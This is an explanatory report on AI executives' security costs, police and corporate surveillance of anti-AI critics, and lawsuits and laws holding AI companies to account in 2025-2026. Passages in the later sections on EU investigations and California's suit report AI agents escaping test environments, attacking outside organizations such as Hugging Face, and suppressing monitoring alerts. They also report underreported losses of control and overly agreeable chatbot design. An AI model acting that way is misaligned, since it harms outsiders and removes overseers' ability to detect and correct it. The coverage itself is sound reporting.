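AI companies were paying for bodyguards well before the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024, and it had to disclose some of the cost when it prepared to go public in 2026. In 2025 it spent $2.75 million on protecting Dario Amodei, more than four times his base salary, and another $1.29 million on protecting his sister Daniela, the company's president (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). The board cited security studies and increased media attention among its reasons.

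In 2025, Meta spent about $8.5 million directly on guarding Mark Zuckerberg and gave him a further $14 million allowance to protect himself and his family. Tesla told shareholders that it paid $2.4 million for 2023 to a security company owned by Elon Musk, and that this was only part of the cost of protecting him.

These figures all cover years before 2026, so they do not show how companies responded to the attacks that April. Some of the 2025 spending may have been a response to Brian Thompson's murder in December 2024. Anthropic did not disclose what it spent in 2024, so outsiders cannot tell how much its spending rose.

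*The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* (Dunham, 2026) describes executive protection as fast becoming a standard part of pay packages. Home security is not standard yet. A little over 29% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 provided it to senior executives, according to a *Financial Times* article that Al Bayan (2026) published in Arabic. *Silicon Valley Embraces New Breed of Bodyguards After Altman Attack, AI Backlash* (Rosenberg) reports that demand for protection grew in Silicon Valley after the attack on Altman's home, and that clients there now want guards who are smarter and friendlier than the old muscular type.

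The guards who patrol AI companies' offices earn much less than executive protection costs. In early September 2026, guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorized a strike over pay, and their union's president asked who could live on $22 an hour in San Francisco. The American Prospect reported that Anthropic advised its employees to work from home.

There is less evidence that fear of attack has changed what executives say in public. Altman asked for calmer language after April. But in June Amodei warned of lasting job losses, and both men still comment publicly on AI and politics. Any softening in their tone could also have a commercial motive, since companies that want customers and investors have good reason to sound hopeful.

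### How Anthropic watches for threats

Besides the man who entered Anthropic's lobby in April, Lin describes a man who had applied for a job there under a false name and allegedly threatened online to harm employees' children, claiming that the company had stolen his work. In June, a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. In August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic banned the account and called the police. The man later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking.

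Liferaft, a security firm that sells threat intelligence, says digital threats against AI executives and data centers rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. The firm benefits if companies are alarmed, and the period includes the weeks after the attack on Altman's home, when people were writing about him far more than usual.

On September 9, 2026, The American Prospect published an investigation reporting that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose AI. The reporter, Daniel Boguslaw, relied on a 2025 podcast, a job advertisement and accounts of the company's reports to police. Cybernews repeated the claim that month, and Common Dreams covered the investigation in *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*.

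On the podcast, two Anthropic security managers discussed Samdesk, a company that alerts clients to risks. One said Samdesk had given them about an hour's warning that a protest would start earlier than planned, which allowed a visiting executive to avoid it. The other said he wanted the company's security work to become more "predictive and preventative". The August 2026 job advertisement offered between $180,000 and $230,000 for an intelligence specialist to track threats around the world. It listed activism alongside terrorism and crime.

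Anthropic did not respond to the *Prospect*. It came closest to an answer in a July statement to *The Wall Street Journal*, which described tracking people of concern as a "person-of-interest process".

The Prospect's evidence shows that Anthropic follows protests and tracks some individuals, but not that it lists people because of their opinions. An analyst may need to follow activism just to know when a march will block the entrance. But Anthropic alone decides what counts as concerning, and the people it tracks usually can't find out that they are being tracked or correct a mistake.

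Anthropic reported the man with the alleged rifle but refused to show police the messages, citing an internal policy. The Prospect criticizes the company for accusing a customer and then withholding the evidence. The policy may have been meant to protect users' private conversations, which many people would want, but it left police to decide how seriously to take a threat they could not read.

### The "anti-tech violent extremism" label

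Government agencies have been watching too. According to Gizmodo, *WIRED* in 2026 obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers. The United States set up fusion centers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that federal, state and local police could share intelligence.

Boguslaw also wrote the *WIRED* article, and Android Authority reports his view that "anti-tech violent extremism" is a newly coined term. Much of what the public knows about the monitoring of AI's critics therefore comes from one reporter who is openly hostile to the practice, and the documents are stronger evidence than his interpretation of them.

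New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that fast-improving AI might help cause both mass protests and "anti-tech violent extremist activity" within five years, especially in big cities, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*. Police can reasonably consider both possibilities, but protests and violence call for very different preparations, and a warning that groups them together may lead officers to see protest as a sign of violence.

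Gizmodo reports that the documents also cite the case of Ziz LaSota, a blogger with a small following among people worried about AI. Authorities have linked LaSota's associates to several killings. The dead include a landlord and a Border Patrol agent but nobody who ran an AI company, so the case is weak evidence of a campaign against technology.

The documents treat some ordinary conduct as suspicious. Android Authority reports that one regional center listed photographing a data center among the activities that can identify "adversarial actors". A saboteur might well photograph a site before attacking it, but so might journalists and neighbors preparing for a zoning hearing, who far outnumber saboteurs. According to Gizmodo, fusion centers also paid attention to town halls and budget meetings, which are meant to let residents challenge officials.

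Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* notes critics' fears that the new category could lead to surveillance and prosecution of peaceful opponents. Although the label on its face covers only violence, the danger comes from the warning signs that agencies attach to it, because officers act on those signs long before anyone has committed a crime.

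### The Philadelphia bulletin

The clearest example of police monitoring AI critics comes from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, the Philadelphia Police Department's fusion center. In a bulletin dated December 4, 2025, it told other agencies that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin in June 2026 in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The bulletin predates the shooting in Indianapolis and the attack on Altman's home by four months, so the monitoring did not begin as a response to them.

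The center based its assessment on news articles, a journal article and Homeland Security reports about public posts. In some of the posts, users had written about burning data centers down or visiting them with explosives. Others, such as a Facebook meme and references to *Dune*, were much weaker evidence.

The references to *Dune* look less silly than they did in December 2025, since the online nickname of Daniel Moreno-Gama, an alleged attacker, also came from *Dune*. They are still almost useless for finding the next attacker, because millions of people have read the novel or seen the films, and many of them joke about it whenever AI is in the news.

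The bulletin acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centers near Philadelphia, but expressed "medium confidence" in the threat and predicted that extremists would escalate. It also named three planned facilities that could attract protests and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so this wording treats the use of a constitutional right as a warning sign of terrorism. A march that blocks traffic may break the law, but it is much less serious than arson.

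The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) could not independently verify the document. A police spokesperson, Sergeant Eric Gripp, declined to discuss it or say whether the monitoring continued, so "admit" in Sledge and Biddle's headline is a little strong. He said officers routinely analyze public information about many possible targets, and that their reports are not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, called the bulletin an effort to demonize community opposition to data centers.

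Police and security agencies have mistaken critics for threats in other movements too. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of gas drilling. According to documents that 404 Media obtained, fusion centers have more recently tried to link people who campaign against Flock, a maker of license plate cameras, to vigilantes who destroy the cameras.

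Private firms are selling similar reports again. Boguslaw (2026) found that several offer companies and government agencies threat assessments of data center opponents, written in the language of counterterrorism. Because these firms make their living from such assessments, they have little reason to tell a client that local opponents pose no threat, even if those opponents are retirees worried about their wells.

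### Critical infrastructure and foreign agents

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns on AI policy, called on the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that dams and hospitals already have. Boguslaw writes in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (2026) that the designation would let companies and federal agencies exchange more information about American citizens. His sources told him its main effect would be more surveillance of AI's critics.

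ARI makes a different case for the designation. It is concerned about attackers who corrupt a model's training data or tamper with its suppliers, and about flaws in a widely used model spreading to everything built on it. Addressing these risks doesn't require watching protesters. ARI is also unlikely to be an industry front, because its president, Brad Carson, helped found Public First, the political network that wants stronger safeguards on AI. Boguslaw's concern is still reasonable, because an agency can use channels meant for stopping hackers to circulate a bulletin about a demonstration. The Philadelphia bulletin traveled through a network that the government built to stop terrorists.

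In September, the Justice Department warned that people who promote a foreign power's goals, even at public demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution, according to *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026). Two days earlier, President Trump had begun posting that opposition to AI was a conspiracy that led back to China.

The Justice Department's warning did not name any protests, so Klippenstein is inferring its target from the timing. The law is also narrower than the warning sounds. It generally applies to people who act at a foreign power's request or under its control, not to those who merely agree with it. China may well try to exploit American arguments about AI, but residents can object to turbine noise without any foreign influence. The warning can still frighten people who have never met a foreign official and cannot afford a lawyer to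 explain the law.

### The case for monitoring and the case against it

Some attackers reveal their intentions beforehand. Moreno-Gama had talked online about "Luigi-ing" technology executives months before the firebombing, and someone who took him seriously might have prevented it. Reading public posts is also less intrusive than searching a home or tapping a phone. Employers owe their staff a safe workplace, and a receptionist should not have to judge alone whether a stranger with an envelope is dangerous.

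Police monitoring is easiest to defend when it protects people who cannot afford their own security. Local officials such as Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson, unlike Amodei and Zuckerberg, have no company to pay for bodyguards, so they would lose more protection than any chief executive if the police ignored online threats.

AI companies are also blamed for failing to report alarming messages. In the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI has had to argue that it had no duty to warn anyone. A company facing such a lawsuit may prefer to report every alarming message. Common Dreams quotes a legal expert who thinks growing hostility pushes these companies to report too many people, including some they know should not be targets. In South Korea, officers went to the home of a man who had threatened Anthropic, apparently as a joke.

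The civil-liberties objection begins with those mistakes, because a system that looks for angry posts about AI will mostly find harmless people. Police will visit some of them, and many more may stop speaking for fear of a visit. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism, which are legal to read, fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in 2013. Nobody seems to have measured whether opponents of data centers have gone quiet in the same way, but the growth in local groups suggests that most have not.

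Monitoring can also waste officers' time, since those reading memes about *Dune* have less of it to follow up on a man who has bought a gun. In 2012 a bipartisan Senate investigation examined more than a year of fusion center reporting and could not identify any report that had uncovered a terrorist threat.

An existing federal regulation offers a sensible compromise. It allows police intelligence systems that receive certain federal funds to keep information about a person's political views only if the information relates directly to crime and there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved. Police could probably keep such information about someone who writes about taking explosives to a data center, at least until they established whether he meant it, but they could not keep it about someone who shares a meme or speaks at a budget meeting. The rule does not bind private companies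 such as Anthropic, but they could adopt the same standard and publish it.

### Lubrano's proposal

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, takes the threat seriously but argues against treating critics as suspects. He recommends that governments break up violent networks while listening to people who oppose AI lawfully, and that executives and researchers get protection based on careful assessments of the threats they face. He wants operators of power grids, data centers and similar facilities to prepare for attacks and keep backups, so that no single failure causes a wider breakdown. He also wants researchers to build a worldwide database of anti-technology attacks and correct old records.

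The database would help settle whether attacks are becoming more common. Backups make sabotage less useful without requiring anyone to monitor people's posts. A grid with more spare routes might have kept many Berlin households connected in January 2026, regardless of who burned the cables or why.

The recommendations on protection conflict with those on critics. Lubrano wants businesses, universities and government agencies to pool their intelligence to protect executives. The Philadelphia center was already pooling intelligence when it put arson threats and disruptive protest in the same bulletin. Lubrano's proposal would need a firm rule about what participants may share, and he does not supply one.

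Lubrano favors engaging with critics because people harmed by a technology deserve a say in how it develops, and because repressing their complaints may push some of them toward violence. He argues that calling anti-technology sentiment a security threat "only amplifies the narratives of the most radical factions". Extremists tell potential recruits that the authorities serve the companies and that peaceful protest is pointless. A police file on a woman who attended a zoning hearing would make both claims easier to believe. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies the accountability gap, expects the same effect.

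Neither man has shown that labeling critics as extremists has caused an attack on an AI company. Moreno-Gama's reported writings are about extinction, not surveillance. The evidence that police depend on activists' cooperation is more direct. Stop AI warned the police about its own co-founder, and PauseAI's moderators kept some of Moreno-Gama's posts for investigators. Activists who expect the police to treat them as suspects have much less reason to cooperate.

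## Holding companies and executives to account, 2025 to 2026

Guards and police can stop an attacker, but they don't help people who believe an AI company has harmed them and want it to answer for that. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another party that can question it, pass judgment and impose consequences.

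A company answers for a product's effects only when four conditions hold. It must have had a duty, such as making the product reasonably safe. Somebody, such as a judge or a regulator, must be entitled to an explanation. There must be proof that the company broke its duty and caused the harm. And there must be a sanction, such as damages or an order to change the product. Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony about Cambridge Analytica met only some of these conditions, because the senators could question him but could not fine Facebook.

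### Lost jobs and single injuries

A graduate who cannot find work because of AI usually has none of the four. No law prohibits companies from selling software that does someone's work more cheaply, and the graduate has no right to question OpenAI or Anthropic about it.

Even if there were such a law, causation would be hard to prove. In a civil case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose AI caused a fifth of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute estimated, or 300,000. Nobody could identify the 300,000 people who would have held those jobs. Each of the 1.5 million people who missed out would have only a one-in-five chance of having lost a job to AI, so all of them would lose in court and the companies would pay nothing for the 300,000 jobs.

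Legislators can avoid this problem by taxing the companies and helping everyone who is out of work, because then no one has to prove who lost which job to which model. The public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed would work roughly this way.

The parents of Adam Raine are in a much better position than the graduate. They can name the victim, the product and the company, and they have transcripts of what ChatGPT wrote. They may fail to prove that ChatGPT caused their son's death, but a court can decide the question and, if they win, order OpenAI to pay them.

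Harm spread over many people is easier to deal with when an institution already measures and divides the cost. Utility regulators do this for electricity, but no regulator does it for the labor market. Because regulators can examine a utility's books, Ohio could make data centers pay for most of the power they reserve without working out how much any one household had overpaid.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

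In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) applied Bovens's definition to disputes in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or govern AI. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and added cases from news coverage and two earlier academic collections. They then narrowed 87 candidates to 43, leaving out manifestos and general online discussion. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half.

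People's demands concerned an AI system's individual decisions, its design, its purpose, the conduct of the institution behind it, or the land and electricity it needed. Many disputes started with a single unfair decision and grew into arguments about who had chosen the system and why. Individuals mostly complained or sued after a personal loss. Advocacy groups responded to harm that affected many people, and unions and employees often objected before any harm had occurred.

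The researchers sorted the responses into six kinds. The table gives one of their examples of each.

| Response | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Denying or minimizing harm | Cruise left out of its first report to regulators that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restricting who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a New York firm |
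| Defending the system | Detroit's police chief blamed a false accusation on poor investigative work, not on facial recognition |
| Keeping information secret | Idaho called its formula for Medicaid budgets a trade secret |
| Conceding little, or late | Amazon appealed a fine and continued the disputed practice in the meantime |

Some of these responses may be justified. A company has a right to appeal, and Detroit's detectives may have done poor work. Pi and colleagues also count Character.AI's free speech defense as an attempt to blame the AI system, although the company mostly argued that Megan Garcia's lawsuit threatened speech by and for its users.

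Some disputes brought compensation for individuals, some changed a system or wider rules, and some achieved almost nothing. Four ended within a year, including the one over the algorithm that graded British students in 2020. In each, the harm was obvious, people knew who had caused it, and the institution had a cheap alternative. Disabled people in Idaho who challenged cuts to their care won a settlement in 2017, but the state had not fully carried it out by 2026. The authors who sued Anthropic won a large settlement because an American court had power over the company, whereas Clearview has avoided paying most of its European fines by arguing that it has no business there.

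The study cannot show how often challenges succeed, because the researchers looked for well-documented public disputes. It would omit a company that fixes a problem after one email or a victim who gives up. It is better evidence of what can go wrong after a challenge succeeds, when an institution may delay or weaken the change it promised.

### State laws and attempts to override them

California has created duties specific to AI. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A separate law on companion chatbots requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on state officials.

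A third California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm on its own. A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument from Air Canada in 2024. Under the California law, a developer can still dispute that its system caused the harm, or argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

The industry and the Trump administration have tried several ways to override state AI laws. After the Senate rejected one proposal in July 2025, Republicans tried to put another into the annual defense bill. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress passed the bill without the proposal. The Federal Communications Commission had also suggested it might override these laws by regulation. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general,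 and 23 others opposed this, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states with such laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or a federal statute overrides it.

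A single national standard would cost companies less to comply with than many state laws, but it has to impose some duties on them. If Congress cancels the states' rules without replacing them, companies save money because they answer to fewer people. A narrowly worded override might still leave states free to sue under consumer protection and nuisance laws that long predate AI.

### Bills to widen or narrow liability

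The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin would define AI systems as products, settling a dispute that has slowed the private lawsuits. Individuals, states and the federal government could all sue a developer over a defective design or a missing warning, and the developer could not use its terms of service to avoid liability.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed giving developers of AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use immunity from many civil suits if they published how their models work and what they do badly. Reckless developers would not be immune. The argument for this is that a doctor can check a model's answer and already owes the patient a duty of care. But a doctor may be unable to detect the error, and then the patient cannot recover anything from the doctor or the developer. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would protect developers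 from liability for large-scale harm, where victims would need compensation most.

The European Commission dropped a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but the European Union's new product liability rules expressly cover software, including AI. They are due to apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, provided the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely. The rules also cover medically recognized psychological harm. A European family in the Raines' position could therefore find it easier to prove causation than the Raines will.

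### The European Union's planned investigations

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, even if no victim has sued. It can fine them up to 3% of their annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

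In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Reports in October that it was already investigating the companies were therefore somewhat premature.

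*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like these. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies have a good textual argument, because the Act generally excludes testing done before a model goes on the market. But legislators presumably exempted research because experiments inside a laboratory do not affect outsiders, and these tests did. If the exemption applies anyway, a developer would have fewer duties under the Act when testing its most dangerous models than when selling its safest ones.

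### The states' cases against OpenAI

American states have gone further than the Commission by suing. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. On October 14, eight more states filed separate suits, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, and they want penalties, damages and stronger protections. Some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls and other protections for young users, and that it would work with states on industry-wide rules.

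The states have reason to expect results. Their suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims about children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But Meta agreed to pay money, and a judge is much less likely to order a company to stop a line of research. Courts also have no established test for whether a model shares human values.

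Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. His first main claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. He argues that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, putting critical infrastructure and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His second main claim is that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive.

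The nuisance claim is the more ambitious one. Lawyers have used nuisance against polluters for centuries, and California used it against three companies that had promoted lead paint. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, ruling that public nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta also has to show a danger to the public at large, but the agents attacked one company. In his favor, nuisance suits are partly meant to end a danger before it injures more people.

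The deception claim depends on what OpenAI knew and what it told the public. Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026). The gap is damaging if both figures count the same kind of event, but much less so if OpenAI used a broader definition for the state than for the public. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents, while OpenAI says it has been transparent with his office.

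California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of profits from the risky conduct, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counts a violation for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading promise, the penalty would be $5 billion. California courts have considerable freedom in how they count violations. In a case over pelvic implants, they counted Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing materials and set the penalty at $302 million.

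OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for detecting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. His complaint has some merit, since Anthropic's model attacked three organizations and California has not sued Anthropic over it. But it is a weak legal defense, because American judges have held since the 1930s, in a case about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry can be careless. Pusateri also did not address whether OpenAI's safety promises were true.

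OpenAI's point about transparency is more serious. Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts as evidence against it, and other laboratories may conclude that they should publish less. Laws that require incident reports reduce this problem, because a company must then report regardless of what its rivals do.

### When an executive is personally responsible

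Bonta sued OpenAI but not Altman. A company's separate legal existence protects its shareholders from its debts, but people are still responsible for their own actions. To hold a chief executive liable for employees' wrongdoing, a plaintiff has to show that the executive directed it, approved it or took part.

Florida has tried to meet this test. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. It names him in the claims for negligence, defective design and public nuisance, among others, but brings the fraud claim over ChatGPT's safety for teenagers against OpenAI alone. The state can seek up to $10,000 per violation for willful deception or unfairness, and "willful" includes cases in which the defendant should have known.

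The state also uses Altman's warnings against him, arguing that he and OpenAI knew, by their own account, that the technology might cause human extinction and released ChatGPT anyway. The warnings show that Altman took some dangers seriously, but a belief that future AI might end humanity is poor evidence that he knew a 2024 chatbot could harm a suicidal teenager. Testimony that his staff had warned him about GPT-4o would be much better evidence.

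Some private plaintiffs make the same allegation. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) also names up to ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants. Suing the investors is unlikely to succeed, because investing in a company does not normally involve deciding how its product works.

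Florida's case has not got far. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state then asked for a temporary order stopping OpenAI and Altman from developing new models without independent guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Even if Florida wins, Altman might personally pay little, because companies commonly pay their executives' legal costs and buy insurance for them.

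Executives cannot insure themselves against prison, but a criminal conviction usually requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had a guilty state of mind. Stewart Parnell, who ran a peanut company, was sentenced to 28 years in prison in 2015 for knowingly shipping contaminated food. Don Blankenship, whose coal company owned a mine where 29 men died, was sentenced to one year for conspiring to break safety rules. American food law is unusually strict, and an executive can be convicted under it for failing to prevent a violation he had the authority to stop, even if he knew nothing about it. No comparable federal law covers AI.

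In April 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was responsible for the shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors reviewed the gunman's chat logs to see whether ChatGPT had aided or abetted him. They subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats and reporting crimes, and organizational charts naming its executives and senior managers on three dates, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The request for names suggests that prosecutors want to know who made the decisions, but it is not evidence that any executive or manager committed a crime. OpenAI denied responsibility and said it had shared information with the police.

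Aiding a crime normally requires intending to help it happen. The law does not recognize a chatbot as having intentions, so prosecutors would probably have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended to help with a shooting. Writing a careless safety policy does not show that intent.

### Trump's threat of jail

On November 8, 2026, Donald Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that somebody at "one of the big ones" had been doing "something bad with AI". He said his administration had called the person and told them to "get ready to go to jail." *Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the person as apparently an executive at a leading laboratory. *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* (IBTimes UK, 2026) points out that Trump gave no name, specific allegation or evidence. Nobody has confirmed that the call took place.

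People online guessed at the name from Trump's mention of a wife and children. These guesses are worthless as evidence and could endanger the people they accuse.

If the story is true, the threat may have stopped something harmful, but it had almost none of the features of accountability. The public does not know what duty the executive broke, no judge saw any proof, and the executive had no chance to respond in public. The government had already punished Anthropic in February, which one federal court called unconstitutional retaliation. A president who can frighten an executive with a phone call can do it to prevent a disaster or to settle a grudge, and outsiders could not tell which.

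### Arguments over stricter liability

The main argument for stricter liability is that companies will take more care if they pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent ten injuries that courts would value at $10 million each, or $100 million in total. If only one victim in five can prove a case, the company expects to pay $20 million without the safeguard, so it saves $30 million by leaving it out. Strict liability helps bring what the company pays closer to the harm it causes, because victims no longer have to prove carelessness, which often requires documents that only the company has.

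Strict liability can also drive out products that do more good than harm. A chatbot feature might be worth $200 million to the lonely people it comforts, do $100 million of harm to a few of them, and earn its maker $40 million. A company that had to pay for all of the harm would withdraw it. Heavy liability could also strengthen the firms that critics already consider too powerful, because large companies can afford insurance and lawyers more easily than small ones.

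Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different products. The case for strict liability is stronger when an agent breaks into a stranger's computers, because the stranger never agreed to the risk and gains nothing from the agent's use. It is weaker for ordinary conversations with adults, since the people at risk also benefit and courts applying negligence law already consider whether the company took reasonable care.

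Liability works least well for the greatest dangers. A company cannot pay more than it owns, a limit Character.AI's remaining plaintiffs may face in bankruptcy court, and after a real catastrophe there might be no courts to hear a claim. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after near misses, when an accident does limited harm but reveals a risk of something far worse. The attack on Hugging Face could be such a case. Setting those damages would be difficult because a jury would have to estimate the harm from a disaster that did not happen.

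### Whether remedies reduce hostility

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's theory of the accountability gap implies that people would be less hostile, and less likely to turn to violence, if someone were held accountable for the harm. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI. Americans' distrust of AI companies did not fall between 2024 and 2026, although several companies agreed to settlements or introduced protections for teenagers during that period. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because most people probably never heard of these remedies and new grievances also appeared.

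The best related evidence comes from medicine. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate their own errors, admit them and offer compensation. New lawsuits later fell by about two-thirds, from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study that measured this drop had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. Some states have tried to encourage apologies by barring patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Another study found that these laws did not reduce lawsuits and may have increased them for some doctors. An apology may do little unless an explanation and money come with it. But both studies counted lawsuits, so they don't show whether patients who accepted a payment were still angry.

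In the short run, holding a company to account may even increase hostility, because people hear the accusations before a court rules on them. Most people learned what chatbots had written to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine because the boys' parents sued, and California said publicly in its suit that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times. A fair judgment at trial might eventually calm people.

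Attacks are too rare to show whether remedies prevent them, so researchers would have to measure anger instead. They could survey people with similar complaints before and after some of them received a hearing or a payment, and check whether anger changed more in that group than among people the companies had ignored. Such a study could include families who sued, freelancers who lost clients, and residents near data centers. Researchers would learn little from it about people who fear extinction, because compensation comes after the harm and these people want to prevent it.
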